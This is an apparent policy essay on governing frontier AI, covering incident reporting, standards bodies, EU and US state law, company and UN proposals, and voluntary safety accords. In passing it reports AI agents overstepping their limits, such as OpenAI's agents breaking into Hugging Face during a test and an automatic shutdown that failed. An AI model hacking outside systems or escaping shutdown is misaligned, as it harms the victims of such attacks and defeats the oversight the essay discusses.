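Companies sometimes object that compulsory reporting makes people less honest. If a report can lead to a fine or a lawsuit, engineers may write less down, and lawyers may remove anything useful from what they do write. The objection is partly right, especially when the reporting deadline runs only from the moment a company learns of an incident, because the company then has a reason not to look too closely.

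But companies are not especially candid when they can choose what to reveal. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) found that managers of American companies tended to withhold news of the more severe cyberattacks. Share prices fell by about 3.6 per cent in the month when a withheld attack came to light, compared with 0.7 per cent for attacks the companies had disclosed. A voluntary system would therefore probably miss many of the worst incidents, which are the ones regulators most need to hear about.

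Aviation has found a better solution. In 2001, Denmark required air traffic controllers to report safety incidents, but kept the reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment, except in cases such as gross negligence. Reports to the national air traffic service rose from about 15 in the previous year to about 980 in the first year of the new system. Controllers had evidently been leaving many incidents unreported, since flying had not become that much more dangerous in a year.

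The comparison is limited because a controller who admits a mistake is an individual worried about his job, while an AI developer is a company with lawyers, competitors and possibly a victim whose servers its agents have attacked. Filing a report should not give the company immunity for the attack. The EU Code offers more modest protection by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal doubts that this will always hold in practice. Lawmakers could also stop regulators from using the report as evidence against the company, but let them prove the same facts from other sources. Failing to report should carry a heavier penalty than most of the mistakes a company might report. California's maximum penalty is currently $1 million per violation, whether a large developer conceals an incident or breaks its own safety framework.

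## Who would set the standard and how it would bind

California can fine a developer that hides an incident because its legislature wrote both the duty and the fine into a statute, but no legislature can do that for the whole world. The people who know enough to write detailed safety tests mostly work for companies, research institutes and standards bodies, which can't punish a developer. The governments that can punish one have few such experts. A common standard therefore needs a way for governments to enforce tests that outside experts write.

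### How a technical text gains legal force

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write technical standards for AI through a joint committee, SC 42. Companies take part through their national standards bodies. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's work on this committee and in a consortium led by the US standards agency, NIST. It also describes a newer effort, Appia, which aims to make safety practices compatible across companies and countries.

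Suppose the engineers on the committee want every developer to run a dangerous cyber test at least 300 times. One country proposes the text, a working group rewrites it, and the national bodies vote. A late draft passes if two thirds of the participating countries that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process usually takes about three years, while OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in little more than one.

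Completing the standard would not by itself bind anyone. A hospital could then require it in a contract, an insurer could charge developers more if they ignore it, or an auditor could certify that a company follows it. Companies can already be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard on managing AI risks. The certificate shows that a company has policies, staff responsible for managing those risks, and regular reviews, but a company could hold it and still release a dangerous model.

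A standard becomes much stronger when a law refers to it. In the EU, the Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to draft a standard to support a particular law. If the Commission accepts the standard, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it meets the legal duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. In the example, regulators would presume that a developer with 300 runs had tested enough, while a developer with 50 would have to prove that its own method was good enough.

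Members of the World Trade Organization must generally base their technical regulations on a relevant international standard if a suitable one exists, so an ISO standard can shape the law of a country that had no one on the committee that wrote it. But this rule covers goods, and it's doubtful whether a model that people use over the internet counts as one.

Standards committees are often too slow for AI. CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI systems, and later that year the European Commission proposed postponing the legal duties that depended on those standards. The EU used a faster process for the most capable models.

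### The legal force of the EU Code

Independent experts drafted the EU's Code of Practice in less than a year, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The Commission and the member states judged it adequate in August 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI describes itself as the first American company to sign. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

The AI Act requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the developer signs the Code. Following the Code is one accepted way to show compliance. The Commission has promised to concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code, while it expects other developers to justify their own methods and answer more questions. However, signatories don't get the presumption of conformity that a standard in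 the Official Journal would give them.

Breaking the Code is not an offence in itself. If a signatory ran 50 tests after promising 300, the Commission could fine it only by showing that 50 were too few to meet the Act's duty to evaluate the model. The broken promise would still be useful evidence, and the Commission must take a developer's commitments into account when it sets a fine.

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It now has four main powers:

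1. It can demand documents and information from a developer.
2. If these aren't enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an interface or to the source code.
3. It can call on the developer to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access can also lead to a fine. The developer can challenge the decision in the EU's Court of Justice.

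These powers could help with the problem that Astra raised. OpenAI judged its own safeguards sufficient without publishing a pass mark, and the Commission could now demand the internal results and hire experts to repeat the tests. But the Act covers models on the European market, so it's much less clear that the Commission could examine a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on sale before August 2025 comply with the Act.

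### What the American states require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave most of the technical content to the companies. Their main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish and follow a safety framework. In California, the framework must explain how the company incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. An ISO standard could therefore gain force there without new legislation. If a developer promised in its framework to run 300 tests, running only 50 would be a violation. But the developer chooses what to promise and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

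New York's law has almost the same scope as California's, but its new office specialises in frontier developers and can write further regulations. California divides the work between its emergency services office and its attorney general. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million per violation. The European Commission could fine a developer with a turnover of €30 billion up to €900 million, so it has far more leverage over a rich company than either state does.

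Neither state requires an independent audit. Developers only have to describe how they use outside assessors. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy statements of five large developers and reports that OpenAI wants every state law to require independent audits, a public safety framework and incident reporting.

With its bill SB 315, Illinois is the newest state in a group that includes California and New York. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) counts the three states' measures as progress towards a common baseline. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, calls this "reverse federalism" because the states act first and the federal government builds on their work. OpenAI already uses one framework for both California and the EU, and CIO Dive reports that national and international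 risk-management standards will inform later versions.

Congress could still override the states. OpenAI supports replacing state rules on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal law exists. Anthropic opposes this unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposals. Governor Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's rules as a national floor.

Twenty organisations and several individuals asked for something similar in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They want the government rather than the companies to set binding standards, with compulsory independent audits and freedom for states to add more. A developer can comply with several minimum standards by meeting the strictest one, so the patchwork of laws that companies complain about is mainly a problem when rules are incompatible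 or when several offices require the same information in different formats.

### What the companies propose

Amodei's September essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposes three steps, starting with the companies. The first, embedded evaluators, has begun at Anthropic. Frontier developers would then agree on common safety standards, and finally democratic and authoritarian governments would coordinate with each other.

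Anthropic also wants a new American agency that can test frontier models and block releases that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Internationally, it favours a standards body that can control pauses, and perhaps an agreement with China to slow recursive self-improvement. It compares such an agreement to SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles.

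OpenAI would build upwards from the state laws. In *Keeping America out in front on AI*, it argues that the US needs a solid national framework before it can lead on international standards. The company would make the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, the government's main testing body. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thezvi strongly agrees with giving CAISI this role instead of concentrating power in the National Security Agency.

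In the meantime, OpenAI has committed to voluntary industry standards "with or without government support". It also promises to argue for compatible international approaches to measuring capabilities and deciding when development should slow or stop. This goes further than most companies' statements, but OpenAI doesn't specify who would decide to slow or stop development. Pielemeier and colleagues point out that it also doesn't address whether CAISI should be able to halt a release.

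Google proposes a Federal AI Regulation Organization (FARO), which the industry would fund and the government would supervise. Before releasing a significantly more capable model, a developer would certify to FARO that it had met the requirements. Established audit firms would visit once a year, at first mainly to check whether the company had followed its own process. The government would have no general discretion to block a release.

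Self-certification is quick, and European manufacturers use it for many ordinary products. It's riskier when only the manufacturer understands the product. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A congressional investigation found that some of these employees had failed to pass on important safety concerns. FARO's auditors could also miss safety concerns if they check only the developer's process.

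Another plan gives the government no role. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which first reported the details, cites people familiar with the plan who hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body is provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

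According to 李's Chinese account of that report, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, work out how companies should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself or who could join. They did not expect Meta or many developers of open-weight models to be in the first round of assessments.

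| Plan | Who would write the rules | Who would check | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Companies first; a new US agency and an international body | The agency, and independent assessors assigned at random | Yes, for the agency |
| OpenAI | States and industry now, the federal government later | CAISI and independent auditors | Not specified |
| Google's FARO | An industry-funded body under government supervision | The developer, with annual visits from audit firms | No general power |
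| SAFA | The companies | Accredited auditors, and possibly SAFA | No legal power |

SAFA's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokers. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had suggested a similar organisation in July, but with US government backing. FINRA works because it has such backing. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. FINRA can therefore end a broker's business by expelling them, whereas a developer expelled from SAFA could carry on as before.

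Companies can bind each other by contract. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating an agreement to test each other's commercial models. A court could enforce it, but only if one of the companies sued, and they could agree to end it at any time.

### Objections from Washington and the industry

The Trump administration prefers self-regulation, and The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes the administration's September accord with executives that way. The White House had earlier considered a public-private regulator and drafted an order, according to 李. The plan stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed new rules. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first.

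The case for voluntary rules is reasonable, since companies can change them within days of an incident, while a statute could force companies to keep using an outdated test for years. But in July, Fortune (2026) described two months in which the administration had restricted and selectively released frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. A published standard would at least let companies know in advance what the government expected, and it would limit the discretion of both officials and developers.

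Meta rejects review before release. Zuckerberg argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed by even a month. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are six to twelve months behind, so a month is between a twelfth and a sixth of that lead. The loss wouldn't necessarily grow with each new model, because a company can train the next one while reviewers test the last. Still, a month's delay is a real disadvantage if a competitor faces no review.

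Zuckerberg would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. This is a good idea because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July, and a government team that first saw the models on release day would have been too late. But early access helps only if someone can act on the findings. Meta opposes reviews that could delay a release and doesn't mention external audits. It trusts companies' own incentives to keep them moving at a safe pace, though OpenAI had those incentives when the break-in happened.

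Smaller developers worry about who would write the rules. Pielemeier and colleagues list Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses, among the competitors that have pushed back. Cohere is concerned that incumbents would define the rules for everyone else. Even well-meant rules can favour incumbents, because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If an audit cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion, but 5 per cent for one earning $200 million. California and New York avoid much of this problem with their $500 million revenue threshold. SAFA's founders could exempt small companies in the same way, and give them and open-weight developers seats on the committee that drafts the standards.

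Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law, has a similar worry. Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so developers could coordinate on safety. Ferguson was "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, and warned that this could look like "moat digging".

His suspicion is more justified for some kinds of coordination than for others. An agreement among competitors to release fewer or weaker products looks like a cartel, even if they make it for good reasons. American courts are more lenient towards technical standards, and since 2004 a federal law has limited the damages registered standards bodies can face. Developers would therefore probably need little new legal protection to agree on how to test a model. An agreement to slow down is harder to defend, and it would be legally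 safer for a government to order the slowdown than for companies to arrange it privately.

### The proposed UN institution

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Call for Control. The President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) reports that 22 leaders from 20 countries supported the call at its launch, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them.

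*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which appears on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland, makes three demands. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols that require testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access. Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold (quoted in Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026).

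"Explore" is a weak verb, and the leaders created no agency. They also set no thresholds and no compulsory testing regime, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. They haven't agreed where to place the institution. Stubb prefers a UN body but wants to keep other options open, so that nobody rejects the idea just because of the UN's name. Støre sees the G7 and G20 as more focused, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale*, which draws on Politico. Keeping options open is sensible diplomacy, but the G7 would leave out China and every developing country.

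The Future of Life Institute welcomed the initiative but wanted more practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, was harsher, pointing out that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could enforce existing laws now, including those against computer intrusion, and make developers liable. He is right that governments needn't wait, but prosecutors act after an attack, and a law on computer intrusion doesn't specify how many tests a developer must run beforehand.

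Guterres pressed the matter again on 23 November at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he called on states to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), he envisages compatible national approaches with comparable assessments and common terms, rather than a single model for every country. The summit's declaration is only a political appeal. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to do most of the persuading.

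Small states have the most to gain from a UN process because they have little say elsewhere. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, asked whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have an off switch. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that she thinks the switch should be a condition of purchase. But Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, and a developer could refuse to sell there. Caribbean states would have a better chance if they all put the same clause in their contracts.

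Countries that take part in setting the standard need to be able to check what others tell them. High-income countries have about 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries have six, according to UN figures in Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. Guterres has proposed a fund to build expertise, with an initial target of about $3 billion, but the summit's declaration named no donors.

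### Lessons from nuclear power, aviation and banking

Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that AI makers should be as accountable as those in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards for aviation, and the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets them for banks. These bodies have much less power than people often assume.

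| Body | What it can inspect | Why states comply |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Nuclear material and sites that states declare, with wider access in countries that accept an additional agreement | Suppliers sell nuclear technology mainly to countries under inspection; the IAEA can refer violations to the Security Council |
| ICAO | How well governments supervise aviation; it does not certify aircraft or airlines | Other countries can restrict a state's airlines |
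| Basel Committee | Whether its members' rules match its standards; national supervisors inspect the banks | Foreign regulators and lenders are wary of badly supervised banks |

IAEA inspectors weigh nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. AI has no substance that is as easy to count. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes and fit on a pocket-sized drive.

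Inspectors could count chips instead. A data centre's total computing in a given period is:

C = n × s × u × t

Here n is the number of chips, s is the number of operations each can perform per second, u is the share of that speed achieved in practice, and t is the time in seconds. With 100,000 chips, 10^15 operations per second per chip and 40 per cent use, the centre performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and would reach California's threshold of 10^26 in about 29 days. An inspector who knew the number of chips and their electricity use could tell whether a training run of this size was possible. He couldn't tell from those figures whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions, or what safeguards were in place. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that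 outsiders can verify and audit. To verify and audit safeguards, inspectors would need access to the developer's records and models.

The IAEA's inspection system is a less encouraging precedent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes full inspections compulsory only for countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. A similar exemption for these countries under an AI standard would cover most of the world's frontier developers.

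The treaty also offers countries help with civilian nuclear power in return. Access to AI models or chips could be a similar incentive. The National (2026) reports that European leaders at the G7 summit in June urged the United States to share its latest models, so allies want this access. But this incentive wouldn't persuade China, which builds its own models, or the United States, which would be the supplier.

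ICAO's experience is more useful. Its 193 member states must recognise each other's aircraft and pilot certificates if these meet its minimum standards, and must report where their own rules differ. ICAO can't ground a plane, but in 2015 it publicly flagged serious weaknesses in how Thailand supervised its airlines. Japan and South Korea then stopped those airlines from adding flights, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand reformed its regulator, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. ICAO set the standard and did the audit, and other countries enforced the standard by restricting access to their markets.

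The same approach could work for AI without a new inspectorate. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, French President Emmanuel Macron said at the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. In the same report, he argued that agreeing to its principles should be a condition of market access. Australia has begun doing something similar on its own. On 10 November, after the Medicare incident, its government announced compulsory protections for every frontier company that wants to operate there, with a new regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists duties to allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks and report incidents rapidly.

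ACS's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that an official review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by its models. The government hasn't yet published a draft law or said which models it would cover. If Australia, the EU and others each write their own tests, developers will have to pass several similar ones. Under one shared standard, a company could use the same results in every market, and a company that refused to be tested would lose many customers at once.

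The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, could be the easiest model to copy. It has no treaty, and both American and Chinese officials belong to it. It relies on its members to write its standards into national law and publishes reviews of whether they have done so. In 2014, one of these reviews found the EU's bank capital rules "materially non-compliant", but the Committee had no way to force the EU to change them. National regulators can apply pressure of their own. The United States, for example, generally lets a foreign bank open a branch only if its home country supervises it properly. A committee of AI regulators could start quickly and improve the technical standard, but it would need similar conditions in national law to put pressure on a country that ignored it.

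### China and the United States

In July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a different institution, a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. Chinese proposals give the UN a central role and put more weight than American ones on developing countries' access to technology. That appeals to governments like Mottley's. The Chinese proposals are less specific about who would inspect Chinese developers.

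China already reviews many models before release. Developers of public chatbots generally have to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration. In 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document for these assessments. Reviewers take a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. Because developers generally have to pass the assessment, the document has real force, but much of the test concerns political content, discrimination and other unlawful material. A separate Chinese framework from 2025 covers loss of control and help with weapons, but it is voluntary.

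China therefore has a power that Meta wants to deny the American government, the power to hold back a release. It uses that power largely for a purpose that Western governments would not accept in a common standard. China and the United States might still agree on a narrow list of tests for biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Neither government wants a terrorist to make a virus or an AI agent to escape from a laboratory, whatever it thinks of the other's censorship or export controls.

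Talks between the United States and China haven't got that far. Axios reported that after Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence that either country had committed to the Bridgetown appeal, and noted that both had stayed out of earlier safety initiatives.

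An incident channel would let one government warn the other that an escaped agent was attacking its networks, but neither could use it to inspect the other's laboratories. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 and signed the first SALT agreements in 1972, which they could verify partly by photographing missile silos from satellites. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but the images wouldn't show what the chips inside are training.

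## Voluntary frameworks compared with a shared standard

In most of the world, no law specifies how a frontier developer must manage the dangers of its models. Developers have made promises instead, some in their own safety frameworks and some jointly with competitors and governments. The main joint promises are the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct (2023), the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024), the White House accord of 29 September 2026 and the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026.

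### Hiroshima and Seoul

The G7 published the Hiroshima code on 30 October 2023. It lists eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. Developers should look for risks before release and for misuse afterwards, publish what a model can and can't do, protect its weights, share information about incidents, and help people recognise AI-generated material. The code goes further on human rights than the three later texts. It says developers should not build systems that pose substantial risks to human rights, and refers companies to the UN's Guiding Principles.

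At first nobody could tell who was following the code. In February 2025, the OECD opened a reporting scheme. Organisations answer a seven-part questionnaire on topics including how they find risks, who is responsible for those risks and how they handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Its first analysis, in September 2025, covered 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Readers can now compare what companies claim to do, but the OECD doesn't check whether the claims are true.

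Sixteen companies made the Seoul commitments at a summit on 21 May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework has to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, and explain how the company will keep the risk below them. If a company can't keep the risk that low, it has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

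This is the strongest promise in any of the four texts, although each company decides for itself what is intolerable. The Seoul commitments also had an unusually wide range of signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Samsung, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

### The White House accord

The White House accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page long. Donald Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text, under which each company promises four layers of control:

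1. It monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensures that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that the company acts on them.

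The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that banks, manufacturers and health companies have used similar arrangements for years. Such arrangements could be useful for AI too. An auditor who had tested the whole chain, from the alert to the stopped run, might have found the fault in OpenAI's automatic shutdown before it failed on 20 September.

The accord doesn't require an auditor to test the whole chain. It also doesn't specify the auditor's qualifications or methods, or require the company to publish the results. In *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), Avani Desai, who heads an assessment firm, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through audits of very different rigour. One might ask its auditor to read the monitoring policy, while the other might pay a team to attack its systems for three months. A company could even have its controls assessed by the firm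 that designed them. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but her warning is correct.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards and best practices, so they may fill in some of these details themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is currently no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties and no federal agency supervises it. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could still punish companies that break their public promises. This is possible because the Commission can act against businesses that deceive the public, but it would be much easier to prove that a company had lied about hiring an auditor than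 that its controls weren't "robust". Cato itself asks who would decide what "robust" means, and what would happen if a new laboratory declined to sign.

The signatories wrote that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Mark Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". But Trump still opposes federal legislation, so for now the accord is mainly a substitute for it.

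### The Paris Declaration

The text published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs on 10 November lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

Other counts differ, mostly because governments published their lists at different times. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day earlier, lists six states and ten companies, including Sakana AI of Japan, which isn't on the Dutch list. It also lists four civil society signatories, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. Libnanews (2026) gives seven companies. The declaration is open to new endorsements, which may explain the higher count Emmanuel Macron gave at the Bridgetown summit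 later in November.

Even the wording varies between national versions. The Dutch and French versions, the latter in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version leaves it out. The omission makes little practical difference in a list of priorities, but it would matter in a standard that companies had to obey.

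The developers' firmest promises are to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build shutdown mechanisms. They also promise to support testing by independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which gives a reluctant company wide discretion to avoid it. Governments commit to secure channels for whistleblowers. The declaration doesn't mention human rights.

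The signatories promise to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to put them in a public repository. Both promises could help a shared standard considerably. If the format includes the test settings, readers can compare results from different laboratories.

The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. A government that adopted a good standard could remind OpenAI or Mistral that they had already promised to follow it. But where no authority has adopted a standard, the commitment requires nothing, and two authorities could adopt different standards. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to advance international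 standards and make AI a priority when his country chairs the G20 in 2027.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration has no shared risk limits, and that the French safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks enforcement power. The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions. BetaKit questions how well the commitments can work without the United States, China, Google and Meta. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, took part in the discussions, but his government didn't sign.

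The two texts of 2026 cover different groups of companies. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed only in Washington, while Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere signed only in Paris. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. A company that didn't sign a text can supply, buy from or compete with one that did, so anyone who wants to know which promises apply to a particular model first has to find out who trained it.

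### Who writes and supervises a company's framework

The joint commitments leave most of the detail to each company's own framework. Safety researchers, lawyers and policy staff usually draft these frameworks, and senior leaders approve them. At Anthropic, the board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review how the company applies its framework. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee.

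These people can restrain a chief executive who is in a hurry, but they all work for the company, sit on its board or belong to a body it created. The public doesn't get a draft to comment on, and no outsider has a vote. The Seoul commitments let companies change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change publicly. California similarly requires companies to publish amendments within 30 days, but the rule doesn't stop a company from lowering its own requirements.

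A framework can still have some force inside a company, particularly if it is precise. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed several failures to follow its own policy, including an evaluation that it had finished three days late. The delay was harmless, but Anthropic could notice and report it only because the policy set a deadline instead of promising to test "where appropriate".

xAI, for example, faced few consequences when it missed a voluntary deadline. It published a draft framework in February 2025, just in time for the Seoul deadline, and promised a revised version within three months. That version was due in May, but the company did not publish it until August. The company drew some criticism, but nobody could fine it or delay its models.

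### How Anthropic changed its pause pledge

A company can rewrite a voluntary safety commitment instead of breaking it. In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards didn't keep up with their abilities. The pledge made Anthropic look different from its competitors, and people who worried about AI often cited it as a reason to trust the company.

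Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals, and it grades itself against those goals.

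One of Anthropic's reasons was that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also said that tests had proved less decisive than it expected in 2023, so it often couldn't show clearly whether a model was above or below a threshold. It added that governments had done little, and that the strongest protection against theft of a model's weights might require a state's help. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

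Critics replied that the pledge had been meant for exactly this situation. A company with a large lead loses little by pausing, so it gives up little by promising to pause only in that case. Anthropic also judges for itself how large its lead is. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen an early draft, understood the reasons for the change but worried that danger could now build up gradually without reaching a point at which anyone had to give a warning.

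Some invented numbers help to show where the two sides disagree. Suppose three companies are at the frontier. In a given year, the careful one has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and each of the others has a 3 per cent chance. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe is:

1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.069

If the careful company stops, this becomes:

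1 − 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.059

The careful company's pause lowers the total risk from about 6.9 to 5.9 per cent if the other companies behave as before. The pause would do more harm than good only if it raised the others' risk from 3 to about 3.5 per cent each. That could happen if they relied on the careful company's research, or if they had been adopting better safeguards because of its example. Anthropic's argument depends on roughly this kind of effect, which nobody has measured.

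The argument is also much weaker against a rule that binds everyone. If all three companies had to pause under the same conditions, none would gain by continuing, and Anthropic recommends such common measures. Its reasons for dropping the pledge therefore mostly support a shared standard.

In the autumn, Anthropic delayed a training run even though its policy no longer contained the old pledge. Outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had kept its written rule on halting development. A company's framework is evidently an imperfect guide to what the company will do, but it's difficult to hold a company to good intentions it hasn't written down.

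### How well companies have kept their promises

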